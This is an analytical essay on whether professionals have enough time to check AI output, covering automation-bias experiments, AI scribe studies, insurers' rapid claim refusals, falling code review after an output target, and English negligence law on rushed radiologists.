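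Doctors with AI often do no better than the AI alone, which is a problem for the idea of human checking. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which two groups of about 25 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without, not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI again did not reliably beat the AI alone. In these written cases, someone had already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. A doctor in a clinic has to do that herself, and she can see things that never reach the AI. The trials are therefore good evidence that adding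 a doctor does not automatically correct the AI, but only weak evidence for removing the doctor.

### Experiments that varied the time

Doctors are less accurate in a hurry even without AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents (doctors in specialist training) answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. A hurried doctor is therefore less likely to have a correct answer to compare with a wrong AI output, even without automation bias.

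Rosbach and colleagues studied the use of AI under time pressure. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in twenty images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of genetic test.

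In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, a participant who had been right two weeks earlier joined the AI on the wrong side of the cutoff. In 29, the AI led a participant from a wrong answer to a right one. By this measure, the AI harmed slightly more answers than it corrected, although the estimates came closer to the true percentages on average. Some of the 38 may not reflect automation bias. A pathologist's estimate could change from 24% to 27% over two weeks and cross the cutoff without any AI involvement, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

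There were 19 spoiled answers out of 280 both with the countdown and without it. The spoiled answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but they were so few and varied so widely that this difference could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that participants relied more on the AI under the countdown. They gave its advice a weight of 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference, as measured by a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1.

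An earlier experiment by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), suggests one reason. People normally accept advice more readily when it agrees with what they already think. Under time pressure this tendency weakened, and the participants seemed less confident and more inclined to follow the AI. Deferring more to the AI can improve their decisions if it is better than they are, but it also removes a reason to look again when they disagree with it.

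*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment with 129 members of the public. They saw pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. Then they learned what a simulated facial recognition system had decided and could change their answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told them so. Seeing its decisions raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain at two seconds, but they would have reached 92.3% by accepting every decision it made.

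When the system was wrong about a pair, many participants gave up a correct answer after seeing its decision. Their accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% in the two-second condition, 45% in the five-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. The difference between conditions was not statistically significant, and Hua and colleagues note that the system made only two errors per condition. They rightly do not claim that haste made people accept more errors. However, participants were less accurate on these pairs when they had less time to look, taking their first and final answers together. Mistaking a traveller for someone else has much the same consequences for the traveller whether the system misled the officer or the officer was wrong from the start.

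The design also prevented participants from looking again, which is one of the conditions of a real check. The photographs disappeared before the system's decision came up, so participants had only their memory and their confidence to rely on. When they had been guessing, they switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases, compared with 6.7% when they had felt certain. A social worker who opens an AI-drafted record three days after a visit is in much the same position.

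Not every study finds that people rely more on automation under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less when time was critical. A person in a hurry can save time by accepting the output or by ignoring it, and the quicker choice probably depends on the task. Accepting a draft that is ready to sign is nearly always quicker than ignoring it.

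Most of these experiments also set time limits in seconds, while professionals usually work in minutes or hours. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary work, in which forty people had either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. It treats it as established that the shorter limit increases reliance, and uses the comparison to test a new measure of reliance. The evidence supports that premise, but it does not yet show that professionals with less time accept a larger share of an AI's errors. The existing trials are too small to rule that out, and doctors' own accuracy falls so sharply under time limits that a hurried check is likely to catch less in any case.

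### How long checks take

Professionals vary widely in how long they spend checking AI output. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, interviewed thirty-nine social workers in seventeen councils about AI transcription tools. Some spent an hour carefully checking a draft, while others, under extreme time pressure, skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the case system, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Both groups had signed off their drafts, because the tools require this before a draft can go further.

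The drafts contained errors, including an invented statement that a person had thoughts of suicide. A mistake like that can affect how other agencies treat someone for years. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly, though she also thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people. The interviews cannot show which workers caught more errors, and part of the difference may come from the length of the meetings. But an hour of checking could easily be more time than it takes to write the record by hand, so the workers who check most carefully may save no time.

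*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers thirty-five studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but objective measurements did not consistently show time savings.

In radiology the effect on reading time depends on the task:

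- Radiologists who had to find every lesion in a liver scan took a median of 30 seconds with AI and 38 without. When the same radiologists reported only suspected metastases, they took about as long with AI as without, *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* found.
- Both radiologists in *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* took longer with the tool, one of them only slightly.
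- A four-month study of 18,680 chest X-rays, described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, found an average saving of 1.5 seconds per image.

On chest X-rays, radiologists saved time only when the AI had found nothing. Only a full reading of those images can catch what the AI missed. A saving of a second and a half is too small to worry about, but if a hospital pressed for larger savings, its radiologists would be most likely to make them on these images.

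*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with a chatbot spent longer on each case than doctors without one and did better on several patient-care tasks. It is hard to say whether the advice or the extra time helped them, so an employer that buys the chatbot but allows no extra time should not assume that its doctors will improve as much.

Tools can make checking faster, though perhaps less reliable. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Those who had to search the source document themselves took longest. A tool that picked out relevant passages and another that used a language model both saved time, but people with the language model also accepted more of the answers and trusted the AI more. Picking out passages and leaving the reader to judge them looks like the safer way to save time.

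### What laboratory studies leave out

These experiments don't show how many errors hospital staff will catch in routine work, because researchers have to make AI errors common in order to study them. Lester and colleagues cut their tool's accuracy from 98% to 79% because the pharmacists would otherwise have had to check far more bottles. People who see an error every few minutes are likely to become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how much vigilance declines over months of nearly perfect output.

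Other features of laboratory studies make people look worse at catching AI errors than they are. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of how physicians learn from evidence against an AI, notes that clinicians usually have the patient's history and more than two possible actions, whereas its participants had little information and a yes-or-no choice. Its participants probably also assumed that someone had already validated the AI. At work, a doctor can ask a colleague, order another test or see the patient again the next day, and she knows that a mistake can harm a real person.

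The kind of time pressure also differs. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists at work usually face too many cases, not a ten-second countdown. A countdown is the same for every image, while a pathologist with a long list can spend twenty minutes on a difficult case and hurry through the easy ones. This is sensible if she can tell which cases are difficult. If she judges difficulty by whether the AI has flagged a case, she will hurry through the cases where it missed something. A long list also tires her over a whole day, and none of these experiments lasted that long.

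### How many errors get through

Three numbers determine how many AI errors survive the check:

expected missed errors = cases × AI error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

As an invented example, suppose a council produces 1,000 AI-drafted records a month and 40 of them contain an error that matters. A ten-minute check that catches 80% of these errors would leave 8 in the files. A two-minute check that catches 40% would leave 24, three times as many.

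A better tool does not necessarily make up for a shorter check. Suppose an update halves the error rate to 2%, and the council's staff, who now rarely find anything wrong, shorten their check from ten minutes to two. If the shorter check misses 60% of errors, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 12 remain, compared with 8 before the update. To match the earlier result, the shorter check would have to catch 60% of errors instead of 40%. The council could not tell from the supplier's accuracy figures that its records had become worse.

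The formula leaves out errors that the checker adds. In the face-matching experiment, people overturned some of the system's correct decisions. If the council's staff wrongly changed 1% of the 960 correct records, they would introduce nearly ten errors, more than the eight that remain after the long check. A tired worker correcting a draft from faulty memory might well make such changes.

The share of the AI's errors that people catch is the hardest of the three numbers to know. A radiologist who finds 90% of all tumours may find far fewer of the ones her tool misses, because small, faint tumours are difficult for both. In the experiments, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 20% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, ultrasound readers caught 30% of its misses, and pharmacists rejected about 80% of the misfilled bottles it approved. These figures come from different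 tasks and tools, so a hospital can learn its own figure only from a system audit that compares the tool's known errors with the reports its radiologists signed on normal working days.

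## How time saved by AI becomes more work

Professionals usually lose the time to check AI output through a series of decisions that each look sensible, and seldom because their employers tell them to stop checking. For example, the hospital raised the radiologist's list from forty scans to fifty-three.

The process begins when an employer buys a tool that promises to save time. PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, reports in *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) that health systems embraced AI scribes because they offered a solution to both burnout and low productivity. These aims can conflict, because a doctor who saves ten minutes can't use the same ten minutes to rest and to see another patient.

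Managers may count the time AI saves before they deduct the time spent checking its output. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* compared simulated primary care consultations with and without an AI scribe. Clinicians spent 36.3% of the consultation on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. A manager who saw only that result might expect to save a quarter of every consultation, but clinicians also had to review and edit the drafts, and their consultations were not significantly shorter overall.

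The employer then resets schedules, staffing or budgets to match the saving it expects. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, has reduced the number of practitioners it provides with remote human scribes from 250 to 35, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. This has cut its costs by $4.4 million, and it has reduced its budget by $2 million. Replacing human scribes can leave doctors with more to do. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a pilot in one emergency department, where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

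If the new schedule leaves no time for checks, staff do them in their own time or do fewer. Few of the resulting errors are noticed right away. The radiologist's manager, who has received no complaints, can conclude in good faith that the new pace is safe, and fifty-three scans a day becomes the baseline for next year's plan.

### Orders, incentives and habits

Sometimes an employer orders the faster pace. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, which left a written record of who decided on that pace.

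Pay can have a similar effect even when nobody tells a doctor to skip a check. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) explains that American doctors' contracts typically combine a base salary with a bonus that depends mostly on the services they bill. A doctor on such a contract earns no bonus for spending ten minutes checking notes, but she does earn one for using that time to see another patient.

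Habits can also form without anyone ordering or rewarding them. In open-source software, outsiders can propose changes to a program, and its regular contributors decide whether to accept them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little previous involvement in the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Some of the changes may have been too small to need a review. But if reviewers have stopped looking, there is no target or bonus to change, and someone has to notice the habit before anyone can correct it.

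### What AI scribes save

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or no AI scribe for two months. Doctors assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those assigned to no scribe (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those assigned to DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, so the time saved per note may have been larger when they used one.

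In the Wisconsin trial, sixty-six practitioners received an AI scribe in three waves, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Afshar and Baumann report that the scribe saved about 20 minutes a day (0.34 hours) on notes, after excluding a few extreme values. The hospital system, UW Health, claimed 30 minutes in its press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes a day, but this drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of values.

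In the largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. The study was not randomised. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, a saving of about 10%, or one minute per patient for a doctor who sees sixteen patients in that time. Their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they apparently spent part of the saving on other tasks in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that these may have included checking documentation for accuracy, but they did not measure this.

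These savings are net of any editing doctors did in the hospital's own record system, but they may leave out editing done elsewhere. Aslim and colleagues describe one version of the scribe Abridge in which the doctor reviews the draft in a separate program before sending it to the patient's record. A log of time spent in the record could miss that review and overstate the saving.

Doctors often estimate that AI saves them more time than computer logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one American medical group, logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different groups because the log analysis included only frequent users, but that should have made the measured saving larger. An employer that bases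 its schedule on a staff survey is therefore likely to overestimate the time saved. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the evidence for a saving in documentation time as low-certainty, and its pooled estimate was compatible with no saving.

The drafts also contain errors. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both scribes. In Wisconsin, an automated assessment of 7,966 notes gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. These high averages don't show how many notes contained an error that could have harmed a patient. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the supplier can change the software without notice, so a scribe may perform differently in the fifteenth week of a trial than in the second. Doctors who have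 learned to look for certain mistakes may then miss new ones.

Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 doctors in one American health network and found that they left 80% to 90% of the AI scribe's text unchanged in the notes they kept. The share rose as the doctors gained experience. The researchers think this is because doctors learn to structure their consultations so that the scribe produces better notes. But doctors could equally be checking less carefully after a long run of good output. Researchers could tell which explanation is right by comparing the accepted text with the recordings, which the network keeps for thirty days.

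### Where the saved minutes went

In the five-system study, clinicians with a scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. None of the systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return, and Rotenstein and colleagues think the visits may have filled slots that were already free. The extra income was about $167 per clinician a month, which the researchers did not compare with the cost of the scribes. If an employer needs income from visits to cover that cost, it may have to ask clinicians to see more patients.

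Aslim and colleagues found a larger increase, of five to six visits a month, and about 20% more billed output. Six long, complex office visits, at 2.8 billing units each, would add only about 17 of the roughly 35 extra units a month. The rest must have come from elsewhere, such as higher charges for visits that would have taken place anyway, so the 20% increase in billing doesn't mean that doctors treated 20% more patients. Aslim and colleagues argue that the scribe recorded complex care that doctors had previously underbilled. That is plausible, but they did not check the bills against the care given. The study also can't show whether doctors saw more patients because of their bonuses, because patients were waiting, or because they preferred seeing patients to typing.

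There is less evidence that scribes shorten the working day. Across the five systems, work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about 20 minutes less of it for every eight hours of appointments, but they also saw nearly two more patients a week.

The time saved often doesn't lead to more appointments or an earlier finish. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, describe the first findings of a national evaluation of AI scribes in the NHS. Most studies they reviewed measured the minutes saved but not what clinicians did with them. Saving two minutes in each consultation may make a doctor's day less frantic without making room for another appointment. Shand and Morris also expect that documentation could take longer at first, while staff double-check the drafts.

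Companies that sell health record systems leave their customers to decide how to use the time saved. In Healthcare Dive's *Could artificial intelligence increase clinician burden?*, Rachel Wilkes of Meditech says that an organisation can schedule more patients in that time if it wants to. Seth Howard of Epic thinks health systems should discuss with their doctors whether to use it for more patients or for flexibility in the day. Some employers have decided in the doctors' favour. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that many health systems no longer insist on a strict financial return, because recruiting and retaining doctors is expensive.

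Researchers at the health organisation Kaiser Permanente warn that health systems risk "squandering the benefits of time savings" if they simply convert the saved time into more visits per clinician. Their commentary on the five-system study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, recommends also counting lower staff turnover and fewer costly errors as returns. A hospital that did so could put a financial value on the time clinicians spend checking AI output, which is only a cost if the hospital counts visits alone.

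### How the NHS measured its savings

In September 2025 Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH) announced the results of a study, sponsored by NHS England, that tested a scribe called TORTUS in more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. According to GOSH (2025), clinicians spent 23.5% more of each appointment in direct contact with the patient, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and an accident and emergency (A&E) department saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

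Vin Diwakar, an NHS England director, described the result as clinicians spending "nearly 25% more of their time interacting with patients". The study measured contact only during appointments, which are just part of a clinician's working time. In a twenty-minute appointment with ten minutes of direct contact, a 23.5% increase would add a little over two minutes of contact. Shortening the appointment by 8.2% would save 1.6 minutes, so a clinician who then spent two minutes correcting the draft would lose time overall. GOSH says that clinicians check and edit every note, but its announcement does not include how long this takes outside the appointment or how many errors they find.

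The national figures come from an economic model based on the assumption that every A&E clinician in England would see one more patient per shift, or 9,259 extra consultations a day. In the model, the time saved on documentation is worth £176 million a year and the additional capacity is worth £658 million. If clinicians use the saved time to see the extra patients, adding the two sums counts the same minutes twice.

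The A&E result comes from one hospital, St George's. It may not hold in a department where patients wait for beds, blood tests or scans, because faster notes would not shorten those waits. An NHS trust that cut staff because of the model would be relying on a saving that nobody had measured there.

### Refusing insurance claims at speed

American health insurers employ doctors and other clinicians to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The insurer pays for the time these reviewers spend on a case, and may also have to pay for the treatment if they approve it.

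In 2023 ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. A program compared the diagnosis on each claim with the procedure and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours.

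Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says the program only matches codes, does not use AI, and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also says the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. A refused claim can still leave a patient with a bill. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed.

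The allegations against UnitedHealth concern a more sophisticated program, nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. For a forecast of twenty days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no room for judgement if the target applied to each patient, and if it applied to their average, they could let one patient stay longer only by having another leave sooner.

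The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the forecasts in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined staff who departed from the forecasts. They also allege that patients who appealed refusals won nine times out of ten. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure, even if accurate, could overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong. UnitedHealth says that the suit has no merit, that the program is a guide for planning care, and that its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

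In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed because UnitedHealth had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Neither the Cigna ruling nor the UnitedHealth ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

California responded to such concerns with SB 1120, a law that took effect in January 2025. Insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history. The AI tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect how the insurer uses the tool.

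A reviewer who signed each refusal in 1.2 seconds could hardly claim to have considered the patient's history. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and no limit on cases per day, so an insurer could technically comply by giving a qualified doctor more files than she can read. The law's reach is also limited because federal law largely governs both the plans that large employers fund themselves and the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case.

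### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of what happens to checking after an employer sets a target. It covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at the software company that emailed its goal, from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company measured the goal by accepted pull requests per engineer each month, and it did not limit spending on AI tools.

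He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They used coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months to show what would probably have happened anyway. Output changed little after the email itself. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI itself increased output by about 46%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

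The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to read, because the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers apparently kept up their careful reviews and handled the additional pull requests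 by approving them. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes without a person.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of accepted changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. Some of the human reviews that disappeared may have been of little use, and the automated reviewers may have caught errors that people would have missed. But a manager who tracked only output and reversals would have seen a success and missed that a third of the changes now had no human reader.

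The company is unusual in having a generous budget and many new programs, but reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures are based on the reviewers' own impressions, and the survey does not show whether they now check less carefully.

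### The case for working faster

Employers have good reasons to want the saved time spent on more work. A patient whose scan nobody has read can also die of a missed tumour. Suppose again that one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, and that the radiologist finds 90% of them when she reads forty scans a day. In a hundred working days she reads 4,000 scans and finds 36 of the 40 tumours. At fifty-three scans a day she reads 5,300, which show 53 tumours, and she would still find 36 even if she missed almost a third of them. A hospital with a long waiting list could reasonably decide that faster reading would help more patients.

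This comparison assumes that nobody would ever read the other 1,300 scans, but a colleague would normally read them days or weeks later. It also ignores what happens to the patients whose tumours she misses. If she found 36 of the 53, seventeen people would be wrongly told that their lungs were clear, compared with four at the slower pace. A patient who has been given a clear report may ignore his cough for another year, while one still waiting knows that he has no result yet. Whether the faster list is better therefore depends on how long scans wait and how many more tumours she misses, and the hospital has to measure both.

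Time saved on paperwork can also improve care directly. Twenty patients interviewed in the Wisconsin trial described clinicians as more attentive and their explanations as clearer. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after thirty days with a scribe. Clinicians also agreed more readily that they could fit in an urgent patient. That study had no control group, but some measures of exhaustion also improved in the randomised trials.

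Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are probably too few to explain all of the drop in burnout. Doctors may benefit mainly because they no longer type while they listen. If so, they might keep part of the benefit even when an employer uses the saved minutes to schedule more patients, though they would still have no time to check the notes.

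### What doctors say about the pressure

The General Medical Council surveyed more than 4,600 British doctors for its 2026 report on working conditions. *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) reports that more than one in four had seen improvements in the past year that helped them provide good care, and that AI was among the improvements they cited most often. Many of these doctors were referring to a new patient record system in Northern Ireland, so the one-in-four figure does not measure the benefit of AI.

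In the same survey, 41% of doctors, and 60% of general practitioners, found it difficult at least once a week to provide the level of care they wanted. They commonly blamed inadequate staffing, heavy workloads and administration. The GMC's chief executive, Charlie Massey, attributed the difficulty to pressure in the working environment, not a lack of commitment. AI tools are arriving in clinics where many doctors are already short of time and usually have a patient or an unfinished task to fill any minute that becomes free.

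The Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland (MDDUS), which provides doctors with indemnity and legal support, surveyed 1,175 doctors across the UK about digital care more broadly. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, reports that nearly half thought digital care could improve their daily practice. Of the doctors who thought it could make their practice worse, 77% cited unrealistic expectations about the speed of care, 77% extra work from follow-up queries, and 74% inaccurate AI advice.

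MDDUS also found that some doctors worry about being left responsible for errors in AI output, although Nazem does not say how many. The organisation has an interest in the question because it defends doctors when patients or regulators hold them to account. Still, its example of an AI-drafted hospital discharge summary that omits an important detail is realistic, especially when a doctor has many more to sign before her shift ends.

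## Whether lack of time excuses a missed error

A professional who misses an AI error because she was rushed may be right that nobody could have caught it in the time she had. Whether that excuses her also depends on what she did about the lack of time and what she signed off on.

Suppose three radiologists at different hospitals each miss a tumour on a chest scan. In each case the AI tool has marked nothing, and the radiologist signs a report that the lungs are clear. Dr Ash has ten minutes for the scan, but she sees that the tool found nothing, answers her email and signs without opening the images. Dr Bell has sixty scans left in the last half hour of her shift, or thirty seconds for each. She has told her manager twice in writing that nobody can read lists of this length properly, and he has replied that the hospital is recruiting. Dr Cole also has sixty scans left in the last half hour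 of her shift, but she has never mentioned the problem to anyone.

### What each of them can be blamed for

Ash has no excuse, because she had the images, the skill and the time, and she chose not to look. She would have been just as careless if the patient's lungs really had been clear, although nobody would have found out.

Bell could not have read the scan in thirty seconds. If it was a CT, a series of X-ray slices through the chest, it could easily contain 300 images, leaving her a tenth of a second for each. It isn't fair to blame her for missing the tumour. But she also signed a report that the lungs were clear, knowing she had no good grounds to say so. She could have written "preliminary look only, full reading to follow" in a few seconds. Her manager knew how little time she had, and her warnings to the manager help to excuse the missed tumour. They don't excuse the wording of the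 report, because the patient and the doctor who ordered the scan didn't know how rushed she was.

Thirty seconds is also only an average. In her half hour, Bell could have given three scans nine minutes each and left fifty-seven for the next day. She could have used the referring doctors' notes to choose the three, picking, for example, a smoker who was coughing up blood. If she had used the tool's marks, she would have passed over the patient with the missed tumour. Leaving fifty-seven people without a result might have been worse than skimming all sixty scans, so she had only bad options. Most people blame someone less for choosing badly in that position, but they still think the person had a choice.

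Cole was no more able than Bell to find the tumour, so she has to answer only for her silence. It is hard to show that her silence caused this miss, because Bell warned her own hospital and nothing changed. But it let Cole's managers go on believing that the pace was safe, which put other patients at risk. When someone could not have avoided a harm at the time, philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot avoid the crash, but others can blame him for setting out exhausted. Cole resembles the driver if she knew the lists were unsafe and could have told someone with the power to shorten them. A trainee in her second week might not know that, but a consultant with ten years at the hospital would. Fear of reprisals would also reduce the blame.

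### What the patient has to prove

A negligence claim requires proof of duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is the easiest of these to prove here, because a radiologist who reports on a scan owes the patient reasonable care even if they never meet.

Judges use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to decide whether there was a breach. The High Court quoted it in *Ireland v Secretary of State for Health*: a doctor is not negligent if she follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would have acted differently. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords added that a judge may reject the experts' opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis.

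No responsible group of radiologists would defend Ash for signing a report on images she had not opened. Bell and Cole are harder to judge. Suppose many departments now spend thirty seconds on any scan their tool leaves unmarked, and an expert witness calls this accepted practice. Under Bolitho, a judge could still find the practice negligent if nobody can explain how a person could read 300 images in that time.

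*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how difficult it is to explain to juries the difference between an understandable miss and a negligent one. Once someone has pointed out a tumour, lay people can see it themselves and find it hard to forgive a trained reader for missing it. The same hindsight could lead jurors to think that thirty seconds was enough time to find it.

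Even a patient who proves a breach may lose on causation. In Bolitho, a two-year-old boy suffered catastrophic brain damage after a doctor failed to come to his bedside. The claim failed because the judge accepted that, even if the doctor had come, she would not have put a tube in his airway, and that a responsible doctor could have made the same decision. Ash's patient could lose in a similar way. If six in ten competent radiologists would have missed the tumour after a full reading, a judge may conclude that Ash probably would have too.

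The patient must also show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Ash could therefore owe nothing for gross carelessness, even though a radiologist who made a much smaller mistake might owe large damages.

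### How English courts treat pressure

The leading case on inexperience is Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1986. A junior doctor had placed a catheter in a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The readings from it were therefore misleading, and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. A more senior doctor, the registrar, checked the X-ray and failed to notice the mistake. Most of the judges held that a doctor must meet the standard of the post she fills, however new she is to it. They cleared the junior doctor because he had asked the registrar to check his work, and found the registrar negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's near-blindness.)

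A trainee radiologist cannot plead inexperience, but she can protect herself by asking a senior colleague to look at the scan. Consulting the AI tool's findings is unlikely to protect her in the same way, because she was supposed to be checking them.

Lord Justice Mustill also made an allowance for emergencies in *Wilsher*. He said that when circumstances force a doctor to do too many things at once, judges should not lightly treat one mistake as negligence. Mr Justice Green took a similar approach in *Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust* (2015). A man had gone to an emergency department on two consecutive days before anyone discovered his brain tumour, and on the first visit a triage nurse had sent him to a GP at the hospital. Green held that he had to judge such decisions in the context of a busy department, where a nurse must quickly decide where to send each patient, and he found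 no negligence.

Pressure is a weaker defence when a doctor leaves out something basic. 12KBW's *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* describes a 2017 appeal about a junior doctor who did not take an adequate history from the parents of a sick child. Lady Justice Thirlwall accepted that harder tasks often go to more senior doctors, but the court treated taking a history as a basic skill and found for the child. Opening the images is at least as basic a task for a radiologist.

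Lack of time is an even weaker excuse when staff give out false information. In Darnley v Croydon (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours to see a doctor. She did not tell him that a nurse would examine him much sooner, and he left. The Supreme Court did not expect a busy department to give every patient a precise waiting time, according to the Australian law firm Makdap, but it required receptionists to take reasonable care not to mislead. The ruling suggests that a court might treat Bell's failure to read the scan separately from her statement that she had found the lungs clear. She had no time to read the scan, but she could still have avoided making that statement.

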